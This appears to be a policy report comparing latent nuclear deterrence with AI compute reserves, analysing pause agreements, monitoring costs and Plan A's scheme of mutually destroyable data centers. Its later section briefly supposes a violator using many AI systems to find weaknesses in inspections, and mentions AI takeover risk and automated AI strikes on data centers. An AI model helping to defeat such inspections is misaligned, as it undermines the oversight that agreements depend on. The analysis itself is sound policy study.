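Fuhrmann adds that the other side must believe it will be safe if it does nothing, a requirement that deterrence theorists often leave unstated. A state that seems certain to build the bomb anyway gives its rivals no reason to hold back, and may give them a reason to attack before it is ready.

Nobody attacked Yugoslavia after Kukoč's warning, but it isn't clear that anybody was about to. Single cases usually have this problem, so political scientists have turned to statistics.

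### What the statistical studies found

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) compiled a dataset of every plant they could find that was built to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. They started with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each plant. The dataset covers 1939 to 2012 and includes 241 plants in 31 countries, ten of which went on to acquire nuclear weapons. They counted a state as latent if it had at least one working plant of any size, and stopped counting it as latent once it had a weapon.

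Fuhrmann and Tkach then tested whether latency affected conflict between 1945 and 2000. Each observation was a pair of states in one year, with one as the possible challenger and the other as the possible target. China and Japan in 1980, for example, would appear twice, once with each country as the target. The outcome was whether the challenger started a militarized dispute, meaning it threatened, displayed or used military force. They added latency to an existing model of such disputes that controlled for other likely causes.

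With other variables held at their averages, latency reduced the target's chance of facing a dispute by nearly 40 percent. If a particular challenger had a 1 percent chance of starting a dispute in a given year, that would fall to about 0.6 percent. The result held when Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for active weapons programs. Latent states also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes at first, but that result disappeared after the same adjustment. Fuhrmann and Tkach called their findings "far from definitive" and stressed that they had shown only a correlation.

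Two years later, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found much less benefit in latency. They also defined latency by enrichment and reprocessing plants, but they used a different research design and counted only violent disputes. Latent states were no less likely than others to be targeted in one, and they were more likely to start disputes and to face American sanctions. Other researchers, using one observation per country per year up to 2004, also found that latency had no significant effect on a state's chance of being targeted.

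These results may be compatible. The distant prospect of a bomb might discourage a rival from making a minor threat or a naval display against a latent state, but it might not stop a rival that had decided the matter was worth fighting over. If so, latency would mainly deter the least important disputes. But the studies differ in other ways, and nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement.

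American policy toward latent states doesn't follow one pattern either. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) found that states with openly declared, laboratory-scale plants tended to receive more cooperative overtures from the United States. The United States might be courting these states to keep them from going further, or their openness might make them easier to work with.

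Fuhrmann returned to the question with different methods in the book *Influence Without Arms*. Its main statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards* (2024), examines what happened after a state first became latent. The chapter takes a design-based approach, choosing comparisons to try to get closer to an experiment, for example by comparing a state that has just become latent with similar states that have not. It covers fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and deployments of American troops. The book concludes that latency can strengthen deterrence and increase a state's influence but can also trigger conflict and arms races. NSI's summary of a talk by Fuhrmann, also titled *Influence Without Arms* (2025), reports that the benefits go mainly to states with restrained programs, while those actively pursuing a bomb risk entrenched opposition and preventive strikes.

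### Selection effects and the number of cases

States do not become latent at random. Most latent states are fairly rich and technically advanced, and several, including Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, have American protection. The Dutch enrichment plant is therefore unlikely to be the reason nobody attacks the Netherlands. Statisticians can adjust for alliances and wealth, but only as well as they can measure them.

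Latency can also look more effective than it is when the states in most danger leave the group by building nuclear weapons. Suppose there are 20 latent states, of which 10 have dangerous neighbors and a 10 percent yearly risk of a dispute, while the other 10 have a 2 percent risk. The average is 6 percent. If five of the endangered states build nuclear weapons, researchers stop counting them as latent. The average for the remaining 15 is then 4.7 percent, more than a fifth lower, even though latency has deterred nobody.

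Preventive attacks can hide failures too. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, both times to stop a weapons program at an early stage. A state that never completes an enrichment or reprocessing plant is never counted as latent in the data, even if a rival attacked it for trying to build one.

There is less evidence than the number of observations suggests. One latent state paired with 100 others over 30 years provides 3,000 observations, but they all concern the same country, with the same plants and mostly the same allies. Fuhrmann and Tkach adjusted their margins of error for repeated observations of the same pair, but that doesn't fully account for causes shared between pairs, such as those that affect Japan's relations with both China and North Korea. The data include only 31 latent states, and even fewer ever tried to use their latency as a threat.

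The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 came too late to be included in any of these datasets. They are two more failures of latent deterrence, but both involve the same country, and they wouldn't by themselves overturn an average across many states.

### How close to the bomb is too close

Latency can also serve to extract concessions, which is harder than deterring an attack. Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* studies weaker states' attempts to win concessions from superpowers, with Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran as the main cases. It argues that a state needs enough capacity to make its threat to build a bomb believable, but with too much it can no longer convincingly promise to stop. Bargaining power therefore does not keep rising as a state gets closer to a bomb, contrary to the common view. New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"* describes his conclusion as a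 "sweet spot" around the point where a state becomes able to make bomb material.

Fuhrmann puts more weight on being close to a weapon. In a 2025 article for War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, he wrote that enrichment or reprocessing plants help deter attacks because they can put a state within perhaps a few months of a bomb. If the state needed much longer, an attacker might expect to stop it in time and would ignore the threat. He also disputed Volpe's claim that being too close undermines a state's influence.

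Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, reconsidered the 2025 article and gave three conditions that make success most likely. The state must be able to make bomb material, it must be able to reassure others that it isn't set on building a bomb, and the stakes must be high, because nobody will believe that a government would build nuclear weapons over something minor. He still thought Germany, the Netherlands and Japan were best placed, since few foreign observers believe any of them has a secret weapons program.

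Iran's failure fits these conditions fairly well. It had the material and the stakes were extremely high, but it couldn't reassure its enemies. That also supports Volpe, because a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent made reassurance much harder. The successful cases are less convincing. The Netherlands hasn't threatened anybody with a bomb, so its success is predicted rather than tested. Analysts also run some risk of circular reasoning if they decide that a state failed to reassure its rivals only after those rivals have attacked it.

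Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, accepts that states on the brink of having nuclear weapons seem to gain some deterrence from that position, but calls latency a slippery concept. The evidence supports only the limited conclusion that latency probably deters some challenges to some states, but may provoke them when a state seems about to build a bomb.

### The AI counterpart of a warhead core

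The most valuable thing stored in a virtual nuclear arsenal is the plutonium core. Making one takes a huge industry, but the core is small, lasts for decades and becomes a weapon only when technicians assemble it with other parts. A finished AI model's weights are similar in some ways. Producing them takes a long and expensive training run, but a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. A state could use them as soon as it had enough chips and power to run the model.

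| Virtual nuclear arsenal | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium core | Weights of a finished model | A person can copy weights but not a core |
| Enrichment or reprocessing plant | Chips | Chips fall behind as newer ones appear |
| Missiles and bombers | Powered data centers | Data centers also do ordinary commercial work |
| Weapon designers | Training team | Engineers can practice on lawful runs |

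Copying is a serious problem for inspectors. They could notice a missing core by counting those left in the store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors could seal the official copy and never know about another.

The comparison also breaks down if the prohibited result is a model that nobody has trained yet. A state with a stored core has already done the slowest part of making a bomb, but a state that wants a model far beyond any existing one has nothing equivalent to store. Weights from an older model would shorten the work only if they were a useful starting point. Chips are the closest thing to a reserve, though they are more like a uranium enrichment plant than a core. An AI version of Mazarr's scheme would therefore have to depend mainly on chips, as Plan A's agreed reserves do.

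The parties would also find it hard to draw up the schedule that Schelling wanted. Weapon designers know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and a test shows whether the design works. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a decisive AI system, or whether a given amount could produce one at all. A state could therefore threaten to resume training without knowing when, or whether, it would have a system that its rivals should fear.

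### Whether second place is too late

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt an opponent, from deterrence by denial, which threatens to stop it from achieving its aim. Schell's argument depends on punishment. A state that can build and deliver eight bombs can destroy eight cities, even if its enemy has 2,000 bombs rather than 20 and finished building them a month earlier rather than a week. To deter an attack, the state only has to preserve its ability to rebuild.

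A second AI model doesn't automatically hurt the owner of the first. What a state threatens when it keeps the means to resume training is mostly denial: if its rival breaks the agreement, it will soon catch up, and the rival will have given up the benefits of the agreement for a brief lead. That threat depends on timing. If both states stop at the same level of capability, the lead of the one that goes first is

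lead = time to detection + breakout time of the second state − breakout time of the first state

In the earlier breakout example, a state with a powered shell, stored chips and a standby team needed 7 months, a state with only the shell needed 16 months, and one with none of these needed 31 months. In the table, the state that breaks out first always has all three assets, and its rival starts as soon as it detects the breakout.

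| What the second state has | Detected | Lead of the first state |
|---|---|---|
| All three assets | Immediately | None |
| All three assets | After 3 months | 3 months |
| Powered shell | After 3 months | 12 months |
| Nothing | After 3 months | 27 months |

The importance of a three-month lead depends on how long the first state would need to turn its model into something that could stop the second program. If that took six months, a rival with equal assets would finish in time, but a rival with only a shell would not. If it took one month, even the rival with equal assets would be too late. These periods are guesses, and much of the disagreement about AI deterrence is about which guess is plausible.

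Those who expect second place to be worthless argue that the leading state could use its AI to extend its lead. A model able to do AI research could improve its successor while the rival was still training its own. It might also break into the rival's computers and sabotage the training run, which takes months on machines that are hard to secure. A nuclear monopoly gives its owner no comparable help in building better bombs. On this view, stored chips help the state that moves first but do little to deter it, so Schelling's race would be worse with AI than with bombs.

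The opposing case begins with the American nuclear monopoly. The United States didn't use its lead to stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Large technical advantages can take longer to exploit than people expect. But the United States had few bombs in those years, so this is weak evidence about a technology that might spread through computer networks in hours.

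A better argument is that the United States and China already have nuclear weapons, which a compute agreement would leave in place. A state that fell behind in AI could still threaten nuclear retaliation if attacked. The leading state's advantage would not be decisive in war until it could disable the other side's missiles and submarines. That might eventually be possible, but it would probably take more than a capable model, because the leading state would also have to build and deploy the equipment.

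The lagging state could also attack the leader's data centers. A one-gigawatt site is large, fixed and hard to protect, and conventional missiles could disable it. This gives the lagging state a form of deterrence by denial that doesn't depend on training anything, but it also revives Schelling's fear of pre-emption. The lagging state's own reserve is vulnerable too, since a few powered shells holding most of its stored chips would be like the two-site case in the bomb example. Splitting the reserve among many smaller sites would make it safer but would slow training and give inspectors more to watch.

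Equal reserves of chips would clearly help if inspections failed, because the rival could catch up sooner. Suppose a state completed a breakout in secret and its rival learned of it only when the model was finished. The cheater's lead would then equal the rival's own breakout time, which is 7 months if the rival had kept all three assets and 31 if it had kept none. A government worried mainly about secret cheating would therefore want a large reserve. But when detection works, the same reserves help the cheater more. If detection took three months, keeping all three assets instead of none would cut the time left to stop a breakout from 28 months to 4.

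## How unused and growing compute shortens the time to respond

Those calculations held each state's computing power fixed. But an agreement that stopped the training of stronger models might let companies keep buying chips to serve their customers. After two years, a state could have many times its original computing power without breaking any rule, and could complete a secret training program much sooner. Using a model of this problem in November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, found that growing compute can make a pause impossible to sustain even if the gap in AI capability between the two countries never changes.

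### Four payoffs and the price of monitoring

In the model, two countries agree to pause research that would make their AI more capable, with the leader six months ahead of the follower. Each can keep to the pause or secretly resume. Gan's example gives each country these payoffs:

- If both pause, it gets 2.5.
- If it advances while the other pauses, it gets 3.2.
- If both advance, it gets 1.0.
- If it pauses while the other advances, it gets 0.6.

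Gan calculates these figures from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 and full control of the technology is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each expects half the control, worth 2, so its payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

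Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0. Monitoring can change this. At intensity m, inspectors who face a cheater make m findings a month on average, and each country pays 27m for the service. If a finding arrives within the response window of w months, the honest country restarts its own program and both get the 1.0 of an open race. A country will comply if

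2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

where e^(−mw) is the chance that no finding arrives in time. This requires m to be at least 0.383 ÷ w. But each country gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and will not spend more than that on monitoring, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Even then, cooperation is possible rather than certain, because two countries that expect each other to cheat will both do so.

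This is a weak form of deterrence. With a 12-month window, an m of 0.0319 is enough to deter cheating, but inspectors would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. Keeping a breakout's chance of success below 10 percent would require an m of 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for.

### A window that shrinks during the pause

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. A follower that cheats later in the pause starts from the same capability with more chips, so it draws level with the paused leader sooner:

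| Month when cheating begins | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, and the two countries can sustain cooperation only until then. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would be better off racing than paying for the inspections.

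Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8 of the planned 36, and doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. The parties could extend cooperation by requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research, which would make the pause safer and so more valuable to both. In the example, cooperation would then last until month 25.5.

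None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides his values for survival and control. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The direction of the result, that a breakout gets faster if usable compute grows while capability does not, is more dependable than the dates.

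Growth in compute could also make a secret program harder to find. Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a company resuming after a year's pause could follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because the total would have quadrupled. Inspectors would then be looking for a much smaller share of a country's data centers.

### When the rivals are equal

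If the two countries have equal capability, a cheater is ahead as soon as it starts, so catch-up time no longer measures anything useful. Gan asks instead how long the cheater would need to build a decisive lead. He measures that lead by Δ, the number of months of full-speed research that would have produced it at the start of the pause. For a breakout d months into the pause,

window = (1 ÷ γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

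γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed. In the example it is ln 2 ÷ 12, so speed doubles every year. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the window is 12 months at the start, 7.0 months after a year and 3.9 months after two, and cooperation can last until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, cooperation can't begin. If an 18-month lead is needed, cooperation can last until month 22.8.

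### Adding a dormant reserve

Gan's model has no stored chips or empty buildings. The extension below is this report's own and uses his figures for equal rivals. Suppose a state has a reserve that multiplies its usable compute by r as soon as it breaks out. Research speed then rises at once by the square root of r, so

window = (1 ÷ γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd) ÷ √r]

With r = 4 and a decisive lead of 12 months, the window at the start of the pause is 12 × log₂(1.5), or about 7.0 months. A year of compute growth has the same effect, because compute quadruples in a year. In general, a reserve shortens the time cooperation could have lasted by 6 × log₂(r) months.

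The extension so far assumes that the reserve is installed and ready to run. If engineers need s months to install it, the cheater has to work with its existing chips until then, and the window becomes

window = (1 ÷ γ) × ln{e^(γs) + [(e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd) − (e^(γs) − 1)] ÷ √r}

This formula applies as long as installation finishes before the cheater would have reached a decisive lead anyway. The table shows both cases for Δ = 12:

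| Reserve | Installation time | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| r = 2 | None | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| r = 4 | None | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| r = 4 | 3 months | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| r = 4 | 6 months | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| r = 10 | None | 4.8 | Never |

The reserve shortens the initial window by five months, and three months of installation restore only about one of them. Installation helps more if inspectors can see it. Under Gan's payoffs, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter, so a seal that gave inspectors at least that chance of noticing that chips had been removed would make the reserve useless for a secret breakout. The state could still cheat with its other chips, but the window would then be as long as it would be without a reserve.

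A state might also reach r = 2 without any stored chips. Gan assumes that a company at full speed uses half its compute for research and most of the rest to serve customers. A government that cut off those customers could roughly double the company's research compute, though the customers would notice the loss of service.

The extension probably overstates the effect of a fixed stock, because it treats r as constant. Suppose the stored chips start with three times the computing power of the active ones, so r = 4. If the active fleet then quadruples in a year and the reserve stays the same, r falls to 1.75. To keep r at 4, the state would have to expand its reserve at the same rate as its active fleet, and other states might find purchases on that scale hard to explain.

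### How far the assumptions hold

The square root is a guess about how much extra chips speed up research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a shortage of human researchers, data or chips for experiments could hold back progress, and that the effect of any one input may change over time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI developers can replace compute with research labor and gets opposite answers from two models. In one, compute and labor are strong substitutes, while in the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, developers need both. A warehouse of chips would shorten the window very little if skilled researchers were the bottleneck, but might shorten it by more than the square root implies if the bottleneck were chips for large experiments.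 For r = 4 with no installation delay, the initial window would be 4.8 months if research speed rose in proportion to compute, and 8.9 months if it rose with the fourth root of compute.

The results depend even more on the payoffs. Gan substitutes the higher catastrophe risks from his own simulation, where an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At first the leader would rather fall behind than race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and cooperation can then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder simulation, where the race carries a 28 percent risk of catastrophe, cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1.

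Gan also assumes that every finding is true. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, and that no comparable method can reliably show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This matters less for counting chips than for judging what they are doing. But if inspectors had a 1 percent chance each month of raising a false alarm that ended the agreement, false alarms would end about 30 percent of 36-month pauses early. False alarms would probably be more common if states were lawfully installing stored chips.

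In Gan's model, inspections cost money but reveal no secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman hold that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose information an enemy could use. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses their view and argues that states could still control superintelligence without fully solving this problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives two examples of resistance to inspections. Soviet objections to on-site visits obstructed arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against biological weapons inspections for fear of losing trade secrets. If exposed secrets meant a loss of just 0.2 for each country in Gan's main example, the critical window would rise from 6.89 to 7.95 months and cooperation would end between months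 14 and 15 instead of at month 18.9.

Gan's most doubtful assumption is probably that a temporary lead is decisive. In his main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The shrinking time to respond is therefore a problem mainly if a country could exploit a brief lead, for example by disabling its rival's computers.

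### When a rival copies the hedge, and when a reserve helps

An unmatched reserve can weaken the other side's threat to restart. With Gan's payoffs, restarting is better than waiting only if a country expects to get more than a third of the control in an open race. If we also assume that control is proportional to research speed, a state with r = 4 would get two thirds and a rival with no reserve would get exactly one third. If the state's reserve were any larger, the rival would do worse by restarting than by waiting, so the hedger would have no reason to fear a restart if it were caught.

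The rival could solve this problem by building a reserve of the same size, which would return the shares to one half and make its threat credible again. It has the most reason to do this when the first reserve is large, installed and out of inspectors' sight. But a matching reserve doesn't lengthen the window. With r = 4 on both sides, either state could build a decisive lead in 7.0 months, and the agreement would be close to failing from the start.

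A smaller reserve could help both sides if it lets an honest state respond sooner. Gan subtracts the time a country needs to restart from the time it has to respond. In his main example, a two-month restart delay ends cooperation at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. For equal rivals with Δ = 12, the same delay ends it at month 6.9 instead of month 12.4. Suppose both rivals could avoid this delay by keeping some chips installed and idle, rather than having to take chips from customers first. If these chips raised usable compute by half, cooperation could last until month 8.9, two months longer than with the delay. If they doubled usable compute, it would end at month 6.4, slightly earlier than with no reserve. The break-even point is a reserve that multiplies usable compute by about 1.9 (r ≈ 1.9).

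Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar trade-off with a simpler model. They study agreements enforced partly by a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could report what the chip does or block prohibited uses. A state keeps to such an agreement if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning by cheating first < 1

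where 1 is the value of continued cooperation. If winning is worth 1.5 and an open race carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, cheating pays only for a state with at least a 74 percent chance of winning. The two-thirds chance that r = 4 would give an unmatched hedger, on the assumption above, is not enough. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent and the same reserve makes cheating worthwhile. A rival with its own reserve would push the hedger's chance back toward one half.

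Aarne and Petrie expect states to respond quickly under an agreement that only monitors chips, because the chips remain unrestricted. They warn that if the agreement collapsed, the same chips could make the resulting race extremely rapid and dangerous. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" for the same reason. Processors that blocked prohibited training would slow such a race. But a state that found a way around the block would have a larger advantage, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

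A faster race after a pause is not necessarily more dangerous than the race the pause postponed. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start of the most dangerous period would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learned anything about safety in the meantime. With more compute after the pause, the developer would spend less time at each of the later, riskier levels of capability. This result depends on the danger of each advance rising only in proportion to its speed. If the danger rose faster, the accumulated compute could make the race after the agreement collapsed worse than the one it had prevented.

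## Reserves agreed in advance: the AI 2040 proposal and its critics

If a state builds up a reserve on its own, its rivals have to guess why and may build their own in response. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead make the reserve part of the agreement. The United States and China would each keep an agreed stock of chips in case the deal failed, and each would give the other the means to destroy whatever it built after the deal began.

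### Stored chips and exposed data centers

The stored chips, or "cold storage", would match the computing power each country had before the deal and would stay out of the rival's reach. If the deal collapsed, both countries would return roughly to where they had started. One of Plan A's co-authors suggests that the parties could add other things to the store over time, such as the weights of models trained by safer but less efficient methods, or chips that have such a model built in and can run nothing else. A country could fall back on those chips for ordinary AI services but couldn't train with them.

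Each country's new data centers would stand where its rival could easily seize them. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo says the United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada. If Chinese troops came for the American sites, he expects the operators would wreck their own chips first. That would be costly, but he thinks it less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centers outside Washington. Plan A puts the sites near the rival out of concern that distant ones would lead to a fight, or that neither side would bother to destroy them.

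A second, technical method would require each country's new chips to receive regular coded messages from the other country, and the chips would stop working if the messages stopped. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, since someone might find a way around the technical one. He is not committed to Canada and Mongolia as hosts, and thinks some country would accept the data centers in return for money, part ownership or a say in how AI develops. The host could also destroy the data centers, and he expects a good deal of squabbling over who gets that power.

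The AI Futures Project calls the scheme "mutually assured compute destruction". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes Plan A's scheme as a version of MAIM. MAIM relies on AI projects already being fairly easy to sabotage, whereas the parties to Plan A would deliberately make their own data centers easy to destroy.

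### Who would gain from a collapse

Tom Davidson criticizes the scheme in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He reports how Plan A projects the world's computing power will be distributed in 2040 and how it would distribute the reserves. The last column of the table below combines those shares with his estimate that total computing power would grow about 10,000-fold after 2030.

| | Share of world compute in 2040 | Share of reserves | Compute in 2040 for each unit in reserve |
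|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% | 4,400 |
| China | 20% | 8% | 25,000 |
| Others | 45% | 12% | 37,500 |

The United States would have 1.75 times as much computing power as China before a collapse, and ten times as much after both sides had destroyed the new data centers. Both would be much poorer, but the United States would have regained its old lead. The countries outside the rivalry would lose most, although some of them would host the data centers.

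The two threats of destruction are therefore unequal. If China punished an American violation and the United States retaliated, China would lose most of its gains under the deal. An American government that regretted sharing its lead might even welcome the deal's collapse, although the economic damage would be a strong reason not to cause it. Negotiators could make the threats equal by storing chips in the 2040 proportions, but the United States would then give up its lead permanently.

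By 2040 the reserves would also be a tiny share of all computing power, which makes hidden chips more important. If computing power had grown 10,000-fold, a country that secretly kept one ten-thousandth of the 2040 total would have as much as all the official reserves combined. China could double its own reserve by hiding 0.0008 percent of the total. Such a stock would hardly matter while the declared data centers were running, but it could matter a great deal after they were destroyed. Plan A would track new chips from the factory, so a large diversion should be difficult, but few inspection systems are accurate to one part in 10,000. Larger official reserves would make hidden chips less important, but they would also make the race faster if the deal failed.

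### Whether China would sign

The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't want such a deal now, because they don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe their position will improve with time. He thinks they might change their minds if they came to fear AI itself, or concluded that the American advantage in chips would keep them behind. According to Astral Codex Ten, an enforced tie would favor China in the second case. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is somewhat more likely than China to refuse, because it is ahead.

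If the deal held until 2040, China would have 36 percent of the two countries' combined computing power. If it collapsed and both sides destroyed their new data centers, China would have 9 percent. If these outcomes are equally likely, China's expected share is about 23 percent, equal to an American lead of 3.4 to 1. By this rough calculation, which considers only computing power, China should sign unless it expects to narrow the lead further than that without a deal. That would require a large gain, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output of AI chips has about one twenty-sixth of the computing power of Nvidia's. But the Chinese government might still prefer to wait if it is confident in its own industry.

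A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the plan treats China as a single actor, when a treaty could make ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his circle, who would decide whether to sign. The reply was that those leaders would be in greater danger, possibly mortal, if the United States won the race to superintelligence. That argument will persuade only leaders who already believe they are losing the race.

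Even if China wanted to comply, it might be unable to prove that it was complying. Kokotajlo worries that chip smuggling has left the Chinese government unsure where all its chips are. If it admitted that it couldn't account for some of them, American officials might assume that it had hidden them in a secret project. He therefore favors either properly enforcing the American export controls or repealing them.

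Davidson worries about the opposite, that the deal would benefit China too much. Besides gaining computing power, China would catch up in software, because Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be much better placed to win a race than it is today. Even after destruction, it would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

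### Dry tinder

Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps build the next one faster. From about 2030, the parties would hold back software progress while computing power kept growing. Davidson compares the new chips to dry tinder because they would make an explosion much faster if the deal failed. Gan's model has the same problem on a smaller scale.

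Davidson starts from two of the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Computing power would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute)

The table applies this formula to his rounded growth figures. For comparison, the last column uses Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

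| Year of collapse | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed-up | A one-year explosion would take | With a square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25 | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 625 | 14 hours | 4 days |

The figures for 2040 are very uncertain. The low and high ends of the growth estimate give speed-ups of about 240-fold and 1,600-fold. It is also doubtful that the relationship would hold over a 10,000-fold increase, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones however many chips there are. But even the smaller speed-ups would leave little time to act. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is one year from superintelligence in 2029 but might be only a month away in 2033.

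Davidson adds that unused software would also accumulate. Companies could keep researching new algorithms but would have to publish them, and the parties would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also have enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

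### Whether anyone would destroy the data centers

The AI Futures Project proposes the destruction scheme to address the tinder problem, but Davidson doubts that the scheme would work quickly enough or that governments would carry it out.

If detection took several days, a secret intelligence explosion might already have finished. If it was still under way, the violator could copy its new models and methods elsewhere just before losing its data centers, then rebuild with a large advantage. It might also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the inspections, so Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work. Kokotajlo instead proposes that companies publish logs from their research data centers as the work happens, so that rivals and outside experts could spot a dangerous project at once rather than wait for an auditor's monthly visit. This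 should work well against a company that takes risks openly, but would help much less against a government that had learned to falsify the logs.

The destruction might also take too long. A violator could fly in troops to defend its sites, and could have secretly disabled the locks on its chips. Davidson proposes keeping each country's armed forces away from its own foreign data centers. He has no similar remedy for a world with three leading powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones within China's reach, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

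Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would choose to destroy anything. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could, under Plan A, deter a state from punishing a violation, because the violator would destroy that state's data centers in return. The damage would also go well beyond data centers. A violator with intact chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so Plan A would make those vulnerable to the rival too. By the late 2030s, chip factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy.

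A government would have good reason to destroy the data centers only if

chance of disaster × loss from disaster > cost of destruction

A 10 percent chance of disaster would be enough to justify destruction a tenth as bad as the disaster it prevented, but destruction half as bad would require a chance above 50 percent. Kokotajlo agrees that destruction would do more harm as more of the economy came to depend on AI. The threat of destruction would therefore become less believable while an intelligence explosion would become faster.

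Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wants destruction to be very costly, so that nobody uses it in a quarrel over tariffs. He expects governments to accept the cost only to prevent something that frightens them more, and to settle other disputes by ordinary diplomacy. But he also describes how this could fail. A new American president favors AI, companies produce a plausible argument that superintelligence would be safe, and other governments think it will probably be fine. They don't dare to wreck the world economy over a small chance of disaster, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo thinks even this would be better than the present race, because researchers would have had several more years to study the danger. He may be right, but he is conceding that a violator could avoid punishment by offering a plausible argument that superintelligence would be safe.

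Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centers automatically if they detected a violation. This would remove the risk that governments hesitate, but they would be unable to stop a false alarm from ruining both economies.

### Limiting hardware first

Davidson leans toward starting with the opposite rule. The parties would ban new chip factories and data centers and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal failed, states that wanted to race would first have to build the hardware. The parties could also change course more easily, because allowing more chips later is much simpler than persuading owners to destroy chips they already have.

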